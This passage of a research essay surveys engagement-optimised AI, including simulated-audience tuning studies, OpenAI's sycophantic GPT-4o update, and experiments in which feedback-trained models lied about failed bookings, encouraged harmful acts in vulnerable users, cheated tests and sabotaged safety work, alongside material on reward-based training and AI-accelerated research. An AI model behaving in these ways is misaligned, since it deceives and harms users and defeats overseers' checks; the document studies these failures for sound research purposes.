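2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 characters, who each read both messages and chose one. The sample characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.
3. The researchers kept the message that the majority chose as a training example and discarded the other.

The first method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the winning messages. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the characters thought of both messages.

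El and Zou then matched each trained model against its untrained version. The 7.5% rise in engagement on social media means that Qwen, after text feedback, won 57.5% of these contests, where 50% would be a tie. The contests involved no real likes or reshares.

They also had GPT-4o check the messages for five kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

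| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism (elections) | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

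Across both training methods, bad behaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were in Llama's disinformation on social media.

### What the headline figure measures

The best-known result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from one model and one method, Qwen with text feedback. In the table, the rate rises from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 flagged posts before training to 49 after, on 1,024 articles. On the same task, Llama went from about 80 flagged posts to 57, so it became more accurate by this measure while also winning more contests.

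GPT-4o checked for any number that didn't appear in the source, and "disinformation" is a strong word for that. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and the trained model wrote 80. That error matters in a news report. But a post that blamed the wrong group for the bombing without using any numbers would have passed.

The paper's summary also pairs some gains and harms from different models. For example, it lists Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share beside Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation. Only the social media figures all come from one model trained in one way.

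El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and type of neighbourhood instead of a life story. This time bad behaviour rose in 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism rose in all 8 of their comparisons, but the other three behaviours rose in only 5 of 12. The best-supported finding is therefore that competition for approval brings more exaggerated selling and more populist language. However, the populism check flags phrases such as "fight for the people", which honest candidates use too.

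Real people took part in only one test, which covered sales. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions that Llama had written before and after training with text feedback, and they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the certainty because it treats the choices as independent, when each person made about 24 of them. The result is reasonable evidence that a model can learn from simulated shoppers what real shoppers like, but it doesn't show that real readers like posts with invented numbers. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who know things about the world, might punish fabrication.

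### Why a proxy drifts

The models' instructions in the social media task were to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". But the simulated users saw only the two posts, not the article. Likes, the proxy for a good post, therefore didn't measure accuracy, and the models faced no penalty for inventing a number.

Whether accuracy then gets better or worse depends on what the audience happens to like. The formula for the ideal tuned model in the library example makes this precise. Let λ = 1/β be the pressure to raise the score r, and let f be 1 for a post that contains an invented number and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

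rate of change of the average of f, as λ rises = Cov(f, r)

where Cov(f, r), the covariance, is positive if posts with invented numbers tend to score above the model's average and negative if they tend to score below it. Nobody has to want falsehoods for falsehoods to spread. They only have to go along with something that the audience rewards, such as vividness. The formula also allows two models with the same audience to move in opposite directions, because each writes a different mix of posts. That could explain why Qwen got worse and Llama got better, although El and Zou didn't test it.

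Training a model to raise its posts' scores can also help readers at first and harm them later. This happens when the covariance between a post's score and its worth to the reader starts out positive and turns negative during training. Suppose a model writes about a new medicine in three ways. A dull, true article has a score of 0 and is worth 1 to the reader. A vivid, true one has a score of 1 and is worth 2. A vivid, false one has a score of 2 and is worth −3, because someone may act on it.

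| λ | Dull, true | Vivid, true | Vivid, false | Average score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.41 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 35% | 61% | 4% | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 15% | 72% | 14% | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1% | 41% | 58% | 1.56 | −0.89 |

(Rounding makes one row add up to 101%.)

Light pressure helps the reader because vivid, true articles replace dull ones, but heavier pressure does harm because most of the remaining gain in score then comes from the false articles. A developer who watched only the score would see it improve steadily down the table.

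Meta has tuned the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be more engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, trained mainly on a reward model that predicts which reply paid annotators would find more engaging. Meta tested each new version on real users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by as much as 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged.

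Version 12 was the failure. Active users engaged 2.9% less, even though the reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, when 50–65% was normal. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team concluded that training had pushed the model into kinds of reply that the reward model couldn't score reliably, and decided to keep later win rates below 65%.

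The team caught the problem because it could compare the reward model's predictions with what users did. Engagement is itself a proxy for whatever good the conversations do. Nie and colleagues tracked preachiness, broken instructions and needless refusals, among other things, but they don't report whether people were better off for chatting more.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

A live test on users does not protect against a fault that users like. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the general model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's standing instructions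 on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old version the next day.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

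Before the release, the automatic evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It followed the users' response and released the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

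This is the clearest public case of user feedback contributing to a fault in a widely used general system, but it rests on OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. The model did flatter people, and the ratings probably contributed, but we don't know how much.

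Ratings may favour flattery because people don't always recognise it, and may like a flattering reply even when they do. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed false claims of authority and intrusive questions, but often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. Some preferred a manipulative reply even after recognising it, because it was comforting or entertaining. The study was too small to show how common these reactions are.

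### Does flattery need ratings at all?

Later research makes it seem less likely that user feedback is the sole cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Before the models were trained to produce preferred answers, they already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

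Training a model on rewards that don't depend on human approval evidently doesn't guarantee that it won't flatter users. OLMo 3 sided with users' stated opinions in 82% of cases after preference training and 94% after a further stage of training on verifiable rewards, which was one of the larger increases.

These models had 3 to 8 billion weights and were trained on fixed sets of preferences rather than on a stream of ratings from ChatGPT's users, so the results don't rule out OpenAI's update as a cause of ChatGPT's flattery. They do suggest that removing the thumbs-up button wouldn't eliminate it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) provides similar evidence. Tuning models for a warm manner raised their error rate by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 points when the user had stated a belief.

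### Manipulating the users who reward it

Flattery may be the mild version of the problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a Llama model of 8 billion weights that had already had safety training, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The results were ugly:

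- As a therapist, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted to hear that.
- As a booking assistant, it learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through, since users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with extreme views.

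In a second version of the therapy experiment, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This behaviour would barely affect an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it.

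Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked somewhat better. But once the booking assistant could no longer get away with lying, it learned to talk people out of the trip instead.

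Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, designed to reward bad behaviour, so their experiment can't show how often this would happen in a real product. They reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to give such feedback, which seems a safe assumption. The experiment does show that safety training doesn't reliably prevent bad behaviour when feedback rewards it. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

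### What experiments on real feeds found

Researchers can study feeds with real users instead of simulations. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared what Twitter's engagement ranker showed 806 users in early 2023 with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Of the political posts the ranker picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users liked the ranker's choices slightly better overall, but not its political posts, so engagement was a decent proxy for what they wanted except in politics.

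The largest tests of how ranking affects people, as opposed to what it shows them, took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months, in a study of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

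Two companion experiments on Facebook, each with about 23,000 users, also found no detectable effect on polarisation. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds. As a result, they saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. The other cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

These results are strong because the samples were large, the assignment was random, and the researchers had committed in advance to what they would measure. Anyone who claims that engagement ranking is the main cause of political hatred has to explain why three months without it made no visible difference. One possible explanation is that three months is short compared with years of use. Another is that participants' friends and favourite newspapers were still tailoring their posts to the old algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024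 that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the "normal" feed in the comparison may have been tamer than usual.

More recent experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The change was small, but the experiment was short and left the feeds otherwise the same.

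Gauthier and colleagues (2026) may explain why switching an algorithm off does so little. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several issues, while those who switched away from it didn't move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching to the chronological feed. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party.

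The experiments support part of Modestino's complaint. Engagement ranking promotes angrier political posts, and the selection of posts can shift opinions a little within weeks, but none of the experiments shows a large effect on readers' attitudes. They mostly measured political effects on American adults, so they provide almost no evidence about teenagers' mental health, the subject of Meta's settlement.

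### Whether the harm depends on a narrow system

The feed ranker in these experiments was narrow, but GPT-4o was a general system and still became sycophantic. Both were rewarded for pleasing people in the moment. A general system can also influence people without engagement tuning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers instructed Google's Gemini 3 Pro to pursue a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, money or health. The model could change what participants believed and did, compared with people who read information cards.

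In the same studies, how often the model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict whether it changed anyone's mind. We therefore can't use the number of extra flagged posts in El and Zou to estimate harm to readers, and nobody has yet measured that harm directly.

A narrow objective is enough to cause trouble, and broad competence may make it worse. A feed ranker can only promote the angriest post already written, but a language model tuned on the same reactions could write a new one for each reader. Like the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, it could also behave worst with the few people who reward that behaviour.

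## Whether simple feedback produces narrow systems or general ones

The newest general systems learn partly from feedback as simple as a click. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the ones marked right. Feed rankers also learn from simple records of what people did, but they can only order posts. The simplicity of the feedback alone therefore doesn't determine whether a system ends up narrow or general. That also depends on what the system had learned before the feedback started and how many kinds of task the feedback covers.

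### How a model learns from right and wrong

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of training with verifiable rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It works like this:

1. The model gets a maths problem with a known answer and writes several attempts. DeepSeek used sixteen per problem, but eight make the arithmetic easier.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a programming problem, the program runs tests instead.
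3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. It divides these by the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.
5. Training makes the text of attempts with positive numbers more likely and the text of attempts with negative numbers less likely.

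The number from step 4 is the attempt's advantage. If a share p of the attempts is correct, then

advantage of a correct attempt = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a wrong attempt = −√(p/(1 − p))

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
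| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success gets a strong push, while a problem that the model always solves or never solves teaches it nothing. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

DeepSeek first applied this to a model that had only been through pre-training. The score depended equally on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, because it had started to check its work and try other approaches.

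A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information about an attempt that could run to tens of thousands of tokens. That is far too little to teach a model French or chemistry. The model learned those in pre-training, and the marks changed how it used that knowledge. A ranker trained only on engagement has no such knowledge.

### From contest specialists to general models

Programming contests offer a fairly direct comparison between specialised and general systems. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a system the company prepared in 2024 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Engineers gave the general model o1 extra training on programming and built a contest strategy around it. The system split each problem into subtasks, wrote 10,000 programs for each, grouped the programs that behaved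 alike, and ranked the groups to choose 50 submissions. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a more general successor, without the elaborate strategy. It had o3 write about a thousand programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computing power to generate. These scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. In training, o3 had also learned part of the engineers' strategy on its own. It would write a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

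The comparison isn't a clean test of generality, because OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, and o3 had more reinforcement learning and newer training data than o1-ioi. Specialising also helped, raising o1's rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1673 to 2214, before an early version of o3 reached 2724. The result supports the narrower claim that better general training can quickly overtake a strategy engineers designed by hand.

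General models also surpassed earlier specialised systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini read the problems in ordinary language, wrote proofs within the contest's time limit, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model.

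Specialised systems then came back in programming. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest system from NVIDIA that scored 535.4 at IOI 2026, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. The run was unofficial and unsupervised. It matched the contestants' conditions only in its time and submission limits, and it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's processors.

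Even this specialist depended heavily on general models. NVIDIA started with its own general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and trained it to imitate solutions written by another, GLM-5.2. With a single attempt at each of the previous year's problems, the trained model earned 59.4% of the points and GLM-5.2 earned 66.0%. The full system improved on single attempts by writing hundreds of programs, submitting ten, and using the scores to guide the next round. A year earlier, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) described a similar search around the general model gpt-oss-120b that reached gold on the IOI 2025 problems. Specialising still helps to win contests, but engineers now usually start with a general model and specialise it.

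### Games without instructions

Laboratories train their AI systems heavily on mathematics and programming, so success there is weak evidence of how the systems will handle unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to test this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%.

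In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is software that connects every company's model to the benchmark's games in the same way. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With that harness, it also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

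The two scores are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the standard harness. OpenAI had already raised the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A system's ability to handle something new evidently depends partly on the software around the model, including what that software lets the model remember.

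ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim it is AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and every one has a definite goal, unlike most of life. The foundation also tested only the finished model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on right and wrong answers. But a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is very hard to reconcile with the idea that systems tuned on simple feedback can do only the tasks they were trained on.

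### New ability, or old ability made reliable

Some researchers think verifiable rewards add much less than these scores suggest. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

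1 − (1 − q)^k

The tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. On one set of science and maths questions, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its tuned version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

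Both results can be true. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and that after training it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts allowed | Base model's average | Tuned model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The tuned model is much more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems than before.

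Some of a base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test.

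Training can get stuck in this way because it needs an occasional success to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance of a correct answer in sixteen attempts is only 1.6%. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a little help with such problems over three rounds. In each round, they picked about twenty problems at the edge of the model's ability, had it learn from a teacher's worked solutions, and then returned to ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while training without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

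That reply only partly succeeds. It shows that a model can get past its old limits during this kind of training, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had found that learning from a stronger model expands what a model can solve, and they left open whether much longer training on rewards alone would do the same.

A better reply is that making a model more reliable at each step can give it new abilities. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training on short problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will finish the proof 36% of the time. The base model could have written that proof in principle, but so rarely that nobody would ever have seen it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, that training on solvable sub-tasks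 builds up solutions that were absent from the base model.

Skills don't always combine this well, though. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on problems that chain several calculations together. Models that had already been trained on worked examples with two parts learned to solve problems with three to five. Models that could do each calculation separately but had not been trained on chained examples did not improve at all. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models better at individual maths skills, but accuracy stayed close to zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

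Researchers have also looked inside the models, but this has not settled the question. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that training mostly strengthens lines of reasoning that dominate from very early on. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that appear only after training and treats them as evidence of new reasoning. But two of these features look more like habits of presentation than new mathematics, since one responds to the phrase "we can write" and the other to the standard wording of a final answer.

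Even if the sceptics are right that the breadth comes from pre-training and the feedback makes it usable, the result is still a general system. Their finding would matter more to anyone who expects rewards alone to take models far beyond what people have already written down.

### Tasks that no program can mark

Most work, such as writing a condolence letter, has no correct answer that a program can check. DeepSeek reported that its first model, trained only with rule-based rewards, was weak at writing and open-ended questions and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. To fix this, it added written examples and reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked teaching the model to exploit them.

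Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how far training on one kind of task carries over to others. They trained each copy of a 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 prompts. One copy was trained on maths problems, and a program marked its answers right or wrong. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, and a reward model scored its responses without a correct answer to compare them with.

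| Test | Before training | Maths, marked by rule | Chat, scored by reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Training on maths problems improved programming a great deal, although the problems contained almost no programming. Maths training helped less than half as much with open-ended requests as chat training did. More surprisingly, chat training improved maths almost as much as maths training did. So training on a single number can improve many abilities at once, even when the number measures approval instead of correctness.

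We should be careful with the last row because another language model judged those answers, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. The gap did remain after an adjustment for length and formatting on a similar test. The study also used good general reward models, which are quite different from counts of hearts or reshares. Yin and colleagues suggest that their reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning. *Writing-Zero* (2025) warns that ordinary reward models for writing generalise poorly and are easy to exploit, and describes a model trained instead to compare pieces of writing according to stated principles.

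Laboratories can also produce a general system out of narrow ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists, each with prompts and rewards from its own field, and then teaching one model to reproduce all their abilities. A program checks the answers where it can, and elsewhere the model itself grades them against a written list of criteria. Customers get one general model even though each specialist had a narrow objective, so counting a laboratory's narrow training runs would reveal little about how general its next product will be.

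### Proteins and weather

In some sciences, specialised systems still clearly outperform general ones. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence far better than a chatbot could by reasoning in words. Google DeepMind trained GenCast, a weather forecasting model, on four decades of records. It beat the leading European ensemble forecast, a set of many simulations, on 97.2% of the measures its developers tested.

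Both fields suit a specialized system. They have large, orderly archives of data and a numerical test of success. The answer is a set of positions or a map of temperatures, which language models have had little training in producing. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about the weather, but not on forty years of pressure readings for every part of the globe.

This advantage may last without making general systems less important. A general model that can't forecast the weather unaided can still run a weather model and explain to a farmer what the forecast means for the harvest. That arrangement looks like Drexler's services, with a general system choosing among them. It would undermine only the strongest version of the general view, in which one model replaces all others.

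### When a small tuned model is the better choice

Most commercial requests are much simpler than forecasting the weather. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues against sending all of an AI agent's requests to one large general model, since many of them are simple. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and a large one for the hardest cases, such as multi-step reasoning or judgements that affect safety.

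The cost depends mostly on how often the small model needs help. Suppose a request costs s with the small model and L with the large one, and the small model passes a share e of its requests on. The average cost of the combined system is

s + e × L

Trying the small model first is cheaper than always using the large one if s/L is less than 1 − e. For example, suppose the small model costs 0.1 cents per request (s), the large one costs 2 cents (L), and 15% of requests are passed on (e). The average cost is then 0.4 cents per request, a saving of 1.6 cents. If tuning the small model costs $8,000, it pays for itself after 500,000 requests, which a bank might handle in a week but a village library never would.

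Undetected mistakes can easily wipe out the saving from using a small model. One extra mistake per thousand requests, at $20 each to fix, would do so by adding 2 cents per request. Small models are therefore best for jobs whose output a program can check, such as filling in a form or calling a tool in a fixed format. They are also useful when speed matters more than depth. Cursor's Tab model, for instance, has to predict an edit before the programmer types it.

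In 2026, Ficek and colleagues compared a small tuned model, which uses 3 billion weights for each token, with an untuned general model that uses 55 billion. On the IOI 2025 problems, the small model earned 48.5% of the points in a single attempt and the large one 45.5%. The small model scored slightly lower on two other sets of contest problems, with 51.0% against 54.0% and 71.6% against 72.6%. Tuning therefore let it roughly match a model that uses about eighteen times as many weights per token, on the one kind of task it was trained for.

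That tuning needed 1.2 million worked solutions from a larger general model. Training on them produced nearly all of the improvement on the IOI problems, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised the score only from 46.7% to 48.5%. When the researchers tuned the large model too, it again scored higher than the small one on all three sets. GLM-5.2 beat them both without this contest training. A company will still often choose the larger model when it wants the best answer, though perhaps not when it needs a million adequate ones.

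The cost of an answer also depends on its length. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model averaged about 120,000 tokens per IOI attempt and GLM-5.2 about 86,000, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per attempt.

Small models don't have to be narrow, either. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for an unusually long time on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The model improved at all of them and stayed competitive with models specialised in one field. The economic case for small models is therefore partly a case for using them narrowly, so that a firm pays only for the generality a job needs.

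### Large shared models behind feeds and advertisements

Feed and advertising systems, the main examples of narrow AI, have also started to follow the foundation-model pattern of spreading the cost of one large model across many uses, though within a single industry. Meta trains a very large model called GEM on records of advertisements and how people responded to them. Running GEM for every advertisement would be too slow and expensive, so Meta uses it to teach hundreds of smaller models, which do the ranking. In late 2025 the company credited GEM with 5% more conversions, such as purchases, on Instagram.

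GEM is general only across Meta's advertising tasks. It can transfer what it learned about shoppers on Instagram to a ranker on Facebook, but it can't write a contract. X's ranker is similarly limited because it uses Grok-1's design but not what Grok-1 learned from its training.

The boundary between narrow and general systems could still become less clear. A ranker that relies on engagement has little data on a new post because few people have reacted to it yet, whereas a language model can process the post's content immediately. A language model could also let users ask in plain words for fewer arguments and more posts about gardening. If platforms build language models into their feeds, the resulting systems will have broad abilities but will still be optimised for engagement unless somebody changes the objective. The narrow-optimiser view would then describe their goal correctly but underestimate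 their abilities.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Tuning a general model for one purpose can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model almost never gave such answers.

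The training apparently strengthened something like a general willingness to harm the user, which the examples of insecure code seemed to imply. When Betley and co-authors changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the tuned model wrote the same bad code, but its other answers stayed normal.

This side effect, known as emergent misalignment, is broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. They also varied the pace of training, but found no strong example of a version that learned the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

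Verifiable rewards can have the same effect if the check is easy to cheat. In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks whose tests it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated evaluations and sometimes tried to sabotage work on AI safety. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehavior, although the model kept cheating.

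Nobody appears to have run this test on a generator tuned on live reshares. Most of the known cases involve plainly bad behaviour, so a generator that learned only to write shorter sentences would probably be fine. One that learned to invent facts to get reshares is more worrying, because it might also become less honest when the same company used it to answer customers' questions. This can't happen with a feed ranker, because all it does is rank posts.

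General systems can also go beyond a narrow job for reasons other than narrow fine-tuning. In 2026, agents from several laboratories acted outside their assigned scope.

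## How far AI is already speeding up AI research, and what forecasters expect

Laboratories can use a new model in their own research months before releasing it to customers. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how this had affected Anthropic, and they published their assessment on 5 November. Until then, the public had mostly had to rely on the laboratories' own claims about how much AI was helping them.

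### What METR examined

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it soon. According to extracts thezvi reproduced, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the efficiency of its training methods, staff numbers, counts of merged code and its spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about fifteen key employees on an agreed list of subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information.

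METR measured improvement with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the estimated rate, Anthropic would make nearly two years of its former progress on the index in one year.

METR's overall judgement is less certain than that interval suggests. Its researchers think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

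### How firm the 1.9 is

A confidence interval covers only the noise in the data under one method of analysis, and other methods give different estimates. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

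The lower figure could be because Anthropic started slowly. METR acknowledges that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would inflate the ratio of its later growth to its earlier growth. In the invented example, if a more typical early rate was 13 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would be an acceleration of only 1.5. The lower figure could also be because Anthropic got more out of AI than its rivals did. If the first explanation is right and Anthropic was catching up, its growth should slow once it has caught up.

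A single very good model can also look like an acceleration when it only raises the line on the graph once, after which progress continues at its old pace. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at released models could argue that this happened with Claude Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026. That is harder to argue once unreleased models are included. The Indian Express lists three, with training runs that finished in July, between August and September, and between September and October, and their scores stayed on the steeper path.

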